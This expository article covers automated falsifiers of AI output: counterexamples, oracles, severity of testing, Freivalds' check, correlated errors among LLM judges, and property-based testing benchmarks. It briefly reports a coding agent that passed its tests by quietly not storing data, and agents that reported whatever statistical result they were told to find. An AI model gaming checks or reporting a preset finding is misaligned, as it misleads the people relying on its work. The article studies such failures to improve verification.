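# Automated falsifiers and cheap adversarial checks of AI-generated claims

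## What it means to check a claim by trying to break it

An automated falsifier is a program or AI system that tries to show that a given claim is false. It may run a piece of code on thousands of inputs until one makes the code fail, look for a number that violates a conjecture, or search a scientific paper for a step that does not follow. The approach is older than modern AI. Programmers have had randomized testing tools such as QuickCheck since 2000, and mathematicians often look for counterexamples before they attempt a proof. But AI systems now write programs, proofs, bug reports and papers faster than people can read them, so people have begun to use machines for the first round of checking.

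On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted another 14 proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they call normal for frontier mathematics. They also found that 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the rest "could have issues".

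The day after the release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards one of the results but found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

Software maintainers have the same problem. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he writes that assessing one report takes hours to days, while fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, describes mathematics as moving from proof scarcity to proof abundance. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, are more pessimistic and expect the volume of manuscripts to overwhelm the finite supply of human attention. A falsifier can save some of that attention, because a claim that a machine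 has visibly broken needs very little of it. But it does not help people understand theorems, which is what DeMillo and Lipton care about most.

### Claims and counterexamples

The definition most useful here comes from Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*. They split a claim into a set of conditions H and a proposition P. The claim is true when every input x that meets the conditions also makes the proposition true:

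H(x) ⇒ P(x)

A counterexample is an input x* for which H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false. One is enough.

One example is the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. Here H(n) is "n is a whole number, 0 or greater" and P(n) is "n² + n + 41 is prime". The formula gives a prime for every whole number from 0 to 39, but the claim is false because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The value n = 0.5 gives 41.75, which is not prime either, but this does not refute the claim because 0.5 does not satisfy H. It is easy to reject a true claim by mistake if you forget to check H.

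### A sorting program that loses numbers

Quicksort is a standard method for sorting a list. The program picks one element, the pivot, puts everything smaller on one side and everything larger on the other, sorts each side in the same way, and joins the pieces. Suppose an AI system writes a version that keeps only the elements strictly smaller than the pivot, the pivot itself, and the elements strictly larger. Any other copies of the pivot are lost because they belong to neither side. Given the list 3, 1, 3, 2, the program returns 1, 2, 3 instead of 1, 2, 3, 3.

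To catch this, a falsifier needs an oracle, which is the rule, reference program or person that decides whether an observed result is wrong. If the oracle is the rule "the output is in order", the faulty program passes on 3, 1, 3, 2 and on every other list, because its output is always in order. Dropped duplicates are a blind spot of this falsifier, meaning a class of errors that it misses however often it runs.

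With the added rule "the output is a rearrangement of the input", the same list exposes the bug, because the output is missing a 3. The new rule isn't enough on its own, since a program that returns its input unchanged would satisfy it.

Even with both rules in place, the falsifier still has to test a list that contains a repeat. Five numbers drawn at random from 1 to 10 include a repeat about 70% of the time, but five drawn from 1 to a million include one only roughly once in 100,000 lists. The falsifier can generate such a list in either case, so a miss is due to chance, and more runs make it less likely.

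Blind spots of this kind also occur well beyond textbook sorting. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly stopping it from storing the data, and the database still passed its tests.

Proof checkers miss a different kind of error. Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the question the mathematician had in mind. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) describes a website that invites people to use their AI agents on 45,232 open problems. Press coverage repeated a figure of 2,616 solved, but reviewers had already classified many of the machine-accepted entries as answers to the wrong question.

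El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much a human still has to read in such cases, using ten results that OpenAI published with Lean certificates in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements a human must check to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But those statements contain 218 definitions written specifically for these results, and only an expert can tell whether each one means what it should.

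An attempt to break a claim can also produce a false alarm, which is a report of an error where there is none. Stenberg describes an extreme case, a security report on curl in which the "bad" function did not exist and the crash and debugging session were invented. Milder cases are more common, such as an input that makes a sorting program fail but is outside H, like a list with a word among the numbers.

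A falsifier can be measured by its recall, the share of real errors it finds, and its precision, the share of its reported errors that are real. Suppose it checks 100 sorting programs, 20 of which are faulty. It reports 15 as faulty, of which 12 are and three are false alarms. Its recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and its precision is 12 out of 15, or 80%. Either measure is easy to raise alone. For example, a falsifier that reported all 100 programs as faulty would have 100% recall but only 20% precision.

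Low precision creates extra work because experts or maintainers must adjudicate, that is, review whether each reported error is real. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Those numbers don't measure precision, because duplicates and harmless bugs also add to the queue, as Stenberg's slides show, and neither is quite a false alarm.

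### Proving, judging and gathering support

A proof establishes P for every x that meets H. A search for counterexamples covers only the inputs it tries, so the claim may still be false if the search finds none, as the forty primes in a row show. How much a failed search should raise confidence in the claim depends on how likely the search was to find an error if one existed. A proof of the claim's negation is also a refutation, and a proof checker can confirm it.

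A judge model is an AI model that reads a piece of work and returns a score or a verdict. A score alone gives nobody else anything to verify. A score of four out of ten for the faulty quicksort doesn't tell its author what is wrong, but a single run on the list 3, 1, 3, 2 shows that the code fails. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, who reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it graded its own work. Newer models grade better, but a grade is still only an opinion until it comes with something that another party can check. The line between a judge and a falsifier is blurry. If a judge model names a particular equation as wrong and explains why, it is working as a falsifier, and its report can go to adjudication.

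Looking for evidence in a claim's favour often doesn't check the claim, though it can feel as if it does. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no such link. Both agents had to use defensible methods, but they could choose which people to include, how to weight them and which other factors to adjust for.

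Each agent reported the result it was told to find. The one told to find a link reported that every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower, p = 0.0006). The other reported an effect of practically zero (p = 0.855).

The two results conflict somewhat less than they appear to. Converted to the same unit, the interval around the null result runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the other agent's estimate. The "no link" analysis was therefore too imprecise to contradict the "link" analysis. Even so, as Fa and Culjak point out, a reader who saw only one of the write-ups would have found a respectable analysis and would not have known that its author had set out to reach that answer. They propose that a result should count as incomplete until it comes with the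 best attempt to refute it.

### What makes a check cheap

Falsifiers are appealing mostly because a refutation can be very hard to find but trivial to confirm. Sinha and colleagues collected 324 subtly wrong programs from programming contests and asked language models for inputs that would break them. The best models of early 2025 succeeded on fewer than 9% of the programs, although, judging by their ratings, they could solve close to half of the underlying problems from scratch. Models have improved a great deal since, so this figure is a poor guide to what they can do now. The procedure for confirming a refutation has not needed to change, and it works regardless of how capable or trustworthy the finder is. A short script verifies that the proposed input meets the problem's conditions, then a computer runs the wrong program and a correct one on it and compares the outputs.

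Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, sorts tasks by how hard they are to verify. He rates checking whether code passes a specific test as easy, and checking whether it fulfils its specification as hard. A falsifier replaces the hard check with a great many easy ones, so it misses any error that none of them tests for.

Some refutations in mathematics can also be checked quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. El Louadi notes that five mathematicians published a human-verified version the same day. The check took more than plugging in a number, because the conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit, so a counterexample has to be a whole family of point sets, with an argument about all of them. Mathematicians can't count on refutations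 to reduce their checking work in general, because only 78 of OpenAI's 372 October results were counterexamples, by Leech and colleagues' count.

Fa and Culjak argue that an agent able to produce analyses with almost no effort can attempt refutations just as easily, so scientists have less excuse for skipping them. But refutations are harder to confirm outside code and mathematics. A programmer can rerun a program, whereas a claim about biology has to be tested against nature, and reanalysing old data is a poor substitute for a new experiment. Even computational runs can't always be reproduced. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% provided the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a particular run.

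Ding and colleagues rank the available checks, with formal proof checkers at the top, then executable tests and physical experiments, and human and model judgments near the bottom. The highest-ranked check that can be applied to the claims AI systems produce in bulk depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | What would refute it | Who or what confirms the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Program ("this code sorts any list of numbers") | A permitted input that gives a wrong output | A written rule or a reference program; the maintainers, where nobody wrote the rule down |
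| Formal statement | A case that meets the conditions and violates the conclusion, or a proof of the negation | A proof checker such as Lean |
| Statistical hypothesis | Data in which a pattern that the hypothesis predicts fails to appear | A statistical test with an error rate fixed beforehand; better, a new experiment |
| Research paper | A mistake in a step, number or citation on which the conclusion rests | The paper's authors or other experts |
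| Fact or forecast | A reliable source that contradicts the fact; an outcome that contradicts the forecast | A person who weighs the sources; for forecasts, the event itself |
| Definition or argument | A case that the definition wrongly covers or leaves out; a situation where the premises hold and the conclusion does not | Readers' judgment, on which they may disagree |

Measuring recall requires a list of all the errors present, and for most AI output no such list exists. Researchers have found several other ways to know which claims are wrong. Theoretical work assumes an error and calculates the chance of catching it. Other studies use programs with known bugs, ask maintainers to confirm findings, or accept only refutations that a proof checker has passed. Some researchers scramble a dataset until the effect is gone, so that any "discovery" in it must be false. Others plant errors in papers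 or ask experts to recheck a falsifier's reports. Planted errors let researchers measure recall directly, though perhaps only for the kinds of errors people think to plant. Confirmation by maintainers measures precision on real bugs but not how many the falsifier missed.

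## What a claim gains by surviving a check

If you know how likely a check is to catch an error, you can work out how much a claim gains by passing it. Philosophers argued about this long before computers did any checking. In 1934 Karl Popper based his account of science on a logical difference between confirming and refuting. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which a thousand white swans cannot prove. The same is true of any claim of the form "every x that meets H also satisfies P". Popper concluded that scientists should try hard to refute their theories and take more seriously the ones that survive.

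The best-known objection to this picture, made by the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that nobody tests a hypothesis by itself. Every prediction also rests on assumptions about instruments, starting conditions and so on, and when it fails, any of them may be at fault. Falsifiers have this problem too. If a sorting program fails a test, the fault may be in the program, the oracle, or the assumption that the input was allowed. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 language models and found that the software for extracting their answers had misjudged the wordier ones. The error had shifted one model's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points, and Chen had to grade everything again.

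The objection has little force in arithmetic. To deny that n = 40 refutes the prime formula, you would have to doubt that 41 × 41 is 1,681. In biology there are dozens of assumptions to doubt, so a refutation often starts an argument.

Popper was vaguer about what a claim gains by surviving a test. He wanted scientists to try "sincerely" to find flaws. In *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014), the philosopher Deborah Mayo objects that sincere effort is not enough, and that Popper never properly worked out what else a test needs. Mayo (2004) counts finding no error as good evidence only if the test would very probably have found one had it been there. She calls such a test severe. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) adds that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if people kept it after doing little or nothing that could have refuted it. Fa and Culjak's agent, which was told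 to link vitamin D to depression, did not run a severe test, because it would probably have reported a link whether or not one existed.

Some Bayesian statisticians deny that severity matters, a dispute that Mayo (2025) takes up. They appeal to the likelihood principle, which holds that evidence depends only on how probable the actual result was under each hypothesis, so what the test might have shown but didn't is irrelevant. The dispute makes little difference for a check that ends in pass or fail, because both sides need the same number, the probability that a wrong claim passes. Mayo uses it to judge whether a claim is well tested, while a Bayesian uses it to judge whether the claim is probable. A claim can be one without the other, as the calculations below show.

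### Checks with a guarantee

Nobody knows how likely most falsifiers are to catch an error. For a few problems, mathematicians can prove a lower bound on that probability. The standard example is a check that Rūsiņš Freivalds invented in the 1970s.

Suppose an AI system reports that the product of two matrices A and B (square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns) is C. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds' check works like this:

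1. Pick a column r of n random digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Compare the two columns. If they differ, C is wrong. If they match, C passes the round.

Each round needs three multiplications of a matrix by a column, or about 3n² multiplications of numbers. In a small example, A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system reports a C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), steps 2 and 3 give (22, 50) and (22, 51), so the check exposes the error, as it also does with r = (1, 1). With r = (1, 0) or (0, 0), the wrong entry is multiplied by zero and C passes.

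If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d. The check passes only if D times r is zero in every row, including the row that contains d. With the other digits of r fixed, changing the digit that multiplies d from 0 to 1 changes that row's total by d, so the total can be zero for at most one of the two choices. At least half of the possible columns r therefore expose the error.

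A wrong product thus survives one round with probability at most 1/2, and 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 1,000 rows, the 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. A correct product always passes, at least in exact arithmetic. (With rounded decimals, tiny discrepancies can cause false alarms, and Duhem would have recognised the problem.)

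The guarantee covers every wrong C, even one designed to pass, provided that the checker draws r after C is fixed. It fails if whoever produces C can see r first, or can keep trying new versions against the same r until one passes.

A similar shortcut works for formulas. Suppose a claim says that two polynomials of degree at most 100 are equal. If they aren't, they agree at no more than 100 points, so evaluating both at a random whole number from 1 to a million will reveal the difference with a probability of at least 99.99%. DeMillo and Lipton, who later became concerned about AI-generated manuscripts, published an early version of this result in 1978.

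Repeating a check only works this well if each round has a decent chance of catching any error that might be present. Fermat's test for prime numbers doesn't meet this condition. It uses the fact that if p is prime and the base a is not a multiple of p, then a^(p−1) leaves the remainder 1 when divided by p. The composite number 221 = 13 × 17 passes with a = 38 but fails with a = 24, so repeating the test with different bases can expose it. But some composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, pass with every base that shares no factor with them. If all the prime factors of such a number are large, almost no base exposes it, so even many rounds will probably miss it.

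*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) extends the idea beyond single calculations. A program checker tests whether a program gave the right output on a particular input, and it may run the same program on related inputs to do so. Suppose a program for deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the labels on their points answers that G and H are different. The checker picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, and runs the program to see whether it says the shuffled network matches G. If G and H differ, a correct program will report a match exactly when G was picked. If they are identical, the shuffled network doesn't reveal which one was picked, so any program gives the answer that fits the pick only half the time. After twenty rounds, the chance of missing the error is again less than one in a million.

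According to a grant abstract archived on Grantome, a check guarantees a program's output for one input at a time, whereas a formal proof of correctness covers all inputs before the program first runs. A check may be enough for a user who needs one right answer now. But someone has to invent a checker for each kind of problem, and most of what AI systems write has no structure that a checker could use.

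### Random tests

Without such a checker, a tester can still run the program on random inputs. Let q be the share of inputs that trigger a bug. One random test misses the bug with probability 1 − q, and n independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

Freivalds could prove that his q was at least one half. Here q is unknown and may be tiny, so the tester has to reason backwards from n tests without a failure. A common convention is to rule out every q for which such a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and so

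q ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than 1% of inputs. After 30,000, that limit falls to 0.01%. In Mayo's terms, 300 clean tests are a severe test of the 1% claim. They are a much weaker test of the claim that the program sorts every list, because they would almost certainly miss a bug that affects one input in a million.

The faulty quicksort, which drops repeated numbers, shows how this can mislead. For lists of five numbers from 1 to a million, q is about 1 in 100,000, so ten thousand random lists would have only about a 10% chance of exposing the bug, and a tester would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. The bound also applies only to inputs like the tester's. After 10,000 clean tests, the tester could correctly say that the program fails on fewer than 0.03% of such lists, but a school that used it to sort exam grades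 would lose repeated grades nearly every time.

### How many survivors are still wrong

The share of surviving claims that are wrong depends on both the severity of the check and how many claims were wrong to begin with. Suppose a falsifier catches 80% of wrong claims and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. This table shows what happens to 1,000 claims when 30% of them are wrong and when 2% are.

| | 300 of 1,000 wrong | 20 of 1,000 wrong |
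|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 240 | 16 |
| Wrong claims that survive | 60 | 4 |
| Sound claims flagged | 70 | 98 |
| Sound claims that survive | 630 | 882 |
| Share of survivors still wrong | 60 of 690, or 8.7% | 4 of 886, or 0.5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 240 of 310, or 77% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

This is Bayes' theorem in whole numbers. The theorem is shorter in terms of odds, the ratio of wrong claims to sound ones. A pass multiplies the odds that a claim is wrong by

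(1 − recall) / (1 − false alarm rate)

which here is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. A flag multiplies them by recall divided by the false alarm rate, which is 8.

Mayo's point about feeble tests follows from the first formula. A falsifier with a recall of 10% and no false alarms multiplies the odds that a claim is wrong by 0.9. If 30% of the claims were wrong to begin with, the check only reduces that share to about 28% among the survivors. The table also shows that being well tested differs from being probable. In the right-hand column, an unchecked claim is 98% likely to be sound, while in the left-hand column a claim that has passed a fairly severe check is only 91% likely to be.

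As AI systems make fewer errors, the precision of a given falsifier falls. A team might measure 77% precision on sloppy work, then run the same falsifier on much better work and find that six flags in seven are false alarms. A precision figure therefore means little without the error rate of the material it was measured on. Precision stays high, however, when a computer can confirm the refutations. If a script throws out every invalid counterexample, the false alarm rate drops to nearly zero, and almost every remaining flag is correct no matter how rare errors are.

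### Ten runs with the same blind spot

Running a falsifier again looks like an easy way to raise its recall. Suppose 10% of errors are invisible to every checker, and each run finds half of the rest. One run then finds 45% of all errors and misses 55%. Someone who measured the 55% and assumed that runs were independent would expect ten of them to miss

0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.25%

The true figure is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 10.1%

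which is 40 times higher. The mistake is hard to notice early on, because two runs really miss 32.5%, where the assumption of independence predicts 30%.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case, in which errors range from obvious to nearly invisible. Each round removes mostly the easy errors, so the later rounds face a selection of hard ones and find less and less. If a share p of the answers is right at the start, and a share m of the wrong ones passes every check, the share of right answers among the survivors is

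p / (p + (1 − p) × m)

This assumes no false alarms. If 70% of claims are sound and 10% of errors are invisible to every check, m never drops below 0.1, so the probability that a surviving claim is sound can't exceed 96%, however many checks people run.

Han also calculates a milder example in which no error is completely invisible to the checks. Half of the answers are right, an average check catches 70% of the errors, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 95.3% of the surviving answers are right, compared with 99.8% if the checks were independent. After ten, 98.2% are right, compared with 99.9994%. If the checks also repeatedly reject some right answers, extra rounds can make the surviving set worse, because they discard right answers faster than they discard the errors that checks tend to miss.

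These calculations use assumed numbers, but evidence suggests that models miss many errors when they check their own work. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models failed to catch, on average, 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when the errors seemed to come from someone else.

### How alike the models' mistakes are

Han advises varying the checkers instead of adding more of the same. The easiest way is to use language models from different companies, but this helps less than one might hope.

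Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random picks among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did pairs of accurate models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using 130 models and a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Errors in the answer keys may account for some of this similarity, since good models will give the same answer when the official one is wrong, and all be marked wrong.

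When models make similar mistakes, they tend to score each other too high. Kim and colleagues had some of the models judge the others and found that a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy.

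Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had already labelled. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

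9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, and keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes.

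Kohli treats the majority view of the 100 people as the truth, and many of the items are ambiguous. But on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best available. If the trend that Kim and Goel found has continued, newer models may be more alike, but we can't tell from these studies.

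Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing model families does so little. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two checkers accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, while halving each checker's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. A more accurate second checker can therefore be worth more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

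Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations in 15 open models and found 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for mixed pairs. Both models accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time in mixed pairs and 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another method of reading the models' verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4% for same-family pairs. Both methods take the verdict from a model's internal activity rather than its written answer, but the formula holds either way.

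The same team describes an easy way to expose some shared errors without knowing any of the answers. The checker asks each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they must share an error. This check also has a blind spot, because it misses a model that is consistently wrong and accepts only the false statement.

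### When agreement is worth something

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports much better results from having each model solve the problem alone, rather than judge an answer, and taking the most common result. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, this method picked a right answer from a pool of candidates 17 times, while a model that scored its own candidates did so 9 times. The whole panel agreed on a wrong answer in only 0.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of 500, and in none of 60 AIME problems. This happened on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions in a broad exam with up to ten options per question.

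Much of the contrast with Kohli's panel probably comes from the number of possible wrong answers. Two checkers that are both wrong about a false claim must agree, because approving it is the only mistake they can make, whereas two models that miscalculate a large number will rarely get the same result. Agreement between models that each produced an answer is therefore better evidence than agreement that someone else's answer looks right.

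Some evidence also suggests that recent models differ more as checkers than the panel results imply. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at deciding whether an AI agent's work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Independent errors could overlap even less. If "overlap" means shared errors as a fraction of all errors either model made, two independent checkers that are each wrong 20% of the time would overlap by 11%. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, also found that adding a review by another model caught more planted errors than repeating a review by the same one.

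A large panel is limited by how often all its members fail at once. Chen proves that for three or more models, data about pairs cannot determine this rate. Two panels can have identical error rates and identical correlations between every pair, while only one has a set of problems that every member gets wrong. A low average correlation therefore doesn't rule out a shared blind spot, and the only way to detect one is to count joint failures directly.

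Chen found that all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%), and that all 18 models in a second test failed on 5 of 63 hard programming tasks (7.9%). On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right, but when dozens of models choose from listed options, at least one usually guesses correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, all the models failed on the same ten.

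The 5.2% is probably too high. Chen's best model solved 83.6% of the MATH-500 problems, whereas Liu got 95.2% on the full set from a single older model by taking the majority answer from its attempts. Some of the 17 joint failures may be errors by the grading software. Failing to solve a problem is also different from failing to spot an error in someone else's solution, so these counts are only a rough guide to falsifiers' blind spots.

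How a panel combines its verdicts also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though sometimes no doubt by luck, so on some questions the majority outvoted models that had chosen the right answer.

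A panel of falsifiers doesn't need to vote if somebody can confirm what its members report. One valid counterexample refutes a claim no matter how many members approved it, so the panel misses only the errors that every member misses. When objections are hard to confirm, as they are for most scientific papers, acting on all of them also means acting on every false alarm. Ten checkers that each independently flag 10% of sound claims would together flag about 65% of them.

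## Programs with known bugs

If you know beforehand which programs are wrong, you can measure a falsifier's recall, the fraction of those programs that it breaks. Researchers either collect wrong submissions from programming contests, where hidden tests or other contestants have already exposed the bug, or plant bugs in working software. In both cases a computer can confirm each success.

### Property-based testing

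An ordinary software test consists of one input and the expected output, such as "3, 1, 2 must give 1, 2, 3". A property-based test checks a general rule about a program on many generated inputs. QuickCheck introduced the method for the language Haskell, and a tool called Hypothesis brought it to Python. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, illustrate it with the same faulty quicksort that loses repeated numbers. The test works like this:

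1. The tester states a property. Here it is that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, each equally often.
2. The tester writes an input generator, which describes what to draw from, such as "lists of whole numbers".
3. The tool draws a list, runs the program on it and checks the property. The property is the oracle, so nobody has to work out the right output for any particular list.
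4. If the property holds, the tool draws another list, up to a set limit. If the property fails, the tool has a counterexample and starts to shrink it.

Suppose the first list to fail is 48, −3, 17, 48, 5. The tool tries simpler lists and keeps each one that still fails. It can delete −3, 17 and 5, because the program still turns 48, 48 into a single 48. It can't delete either 48, because the program handles a list of one number correctly. Next it tries smaller numbers. Lowering only one 48 would remove the repeat, and the program would no longer fail, so the tool has to lower both together, and it ends with 0, 0. A programmer who sees 0, 0 turn into 0 doesn't have to check whether the −3 mattered.

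Whether a test catches a bug depends heavily on how its inputs are generated. If list elements are drawn from too wide a range, for example, the lists rarely contain a repeat, and the test can miss bugs that only repeats trigger. Jing and colleagues allow each test 200 inputs. By the 3/n rule, this gives a 95% chance of catching a bug only if at least 1.5% of the generated inputs trigger it.

Finding a good property to test can be harder than finding good inputs. One common choice is the round trip, in which the test encodes some data, decodes it and expects to get the original back. Another is to compare the program with a slow but simple reference version. Round trips can miss bugs because a mistake in the encoder can cancel out a matching mistake in the decoder. Jing and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which an AI agent tested a calendar library by reading the exported text back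 with the library's own faulty parser.

### 365 planted bugs

PBT-Bench measures how well AI agents write such tests. It has 100 problems with 365 planted bugs in 40 Python libraries. A language model proposed the bugs and the researchers reviewed each one. Each bug had to violate a documented rule, go undetected by the library's existing tests and be hard to notice in the code. The agent receives the faulty library with its documentation and writes a file of tests. It gets credit for a bug if at least one test fails on the faulty library and passes when only that bug is fixed.

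A test that requires behavior the documentation doesn't specify fails on both versions and receives no credit. This keeps false alarms out of the recall figures, so a maintainer can't use those figures to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

When instructed to use Hypothesis and to cover everything in the documentation, eight models found between 42% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 83% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model that Jing and colleagues added later, found 81%, which is within the margin of error of Sonnet's result.

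With an open-ended prompt that asked for a test that fails on the current library, Opus 4.8 found only 39% of the bugs. It found at least one bug in about 97% of the problems but all the bugs in only 12%. It typically wrote two tests and stopped, even though the prompt mentioned that there might be several issues and asked for as many as possible. Sonnet 4.6 typically wrote eight tests and found 77%. A short prompt that only required Hypothesis and full coverage of the specification brought Opus's recall back to 81%, so Opus was able to write the tests. Recall therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, and someone who runs a strong model with a casual prompt may get half the recall they expect. However, Grok 4.1 Fast did 8 percentage points worse with the longer instructions.

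Jing and colleagues sorted 160 missed bugs from the runs with Hypothesis. In 31% of them, the agent had told the tool to discard certain inputs, including those that trigger the bug. For example, Sonnet 4.6 wrote a test that discarded every case with two equal values, when the bug only appeared with equal values. More runs might otherwise have found such a bug, but they can't once the test discards the inputs that trigger it. In another 31%, the generator drew from the wrong range. With the open-ended prompt, most of the failures (59%) came from tests whose expected value was wrong.

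The eight original models and two prompts make 16 combinations, which together found 363 of the 365 bugs (99.5%). A bug counted as found only if at least one combination found it in at least two of its three runs. The best single combination found 86.8%. Sonnet 4.6 run with both prompts found 95.1%, which accounts for most of the improvement, so the second prompt helped more than all the other models.

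This is much better than the panels of judges did, but the benchmark favours such a result. It includes only bugs that the researchers already had a test to find, which excludes any bug the method cannot detect. Even so, one of the two remaining bugs is easy to trigger. It affects a function that merges one two-way dictionary into another. About 70% of ordinary inputs expose the bug once a test makes that call, but the agents rarely made it.

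### Wrong answers from programming contests

Contest submissions contain bugs that nobody planted. Sinha and colleagues built their benchmark, REFUTE, from wrong submissions to Codeforces, a large contest site, between January 2024 and January 2025. They filtered 647 candidates down to 324, favoring programs by highly rated contestants. In one round of filtering, a language model wrote a random test generator from the problem statement alone. They removed the 58 of 403 programs that failed these tests.

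The models in the main experiment saw both the problem and the incorrect program. They had to write code that prints an input that makes the program fail, which let them produce inputs too long to type out. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had a success rate of under 9%, even though it could run code and try again.

The filtering explains part of the low figure. Running the random tests first and then asking the best model about the remaining programs would have broken up to 23% of the combined 382, mostly through the random tests.

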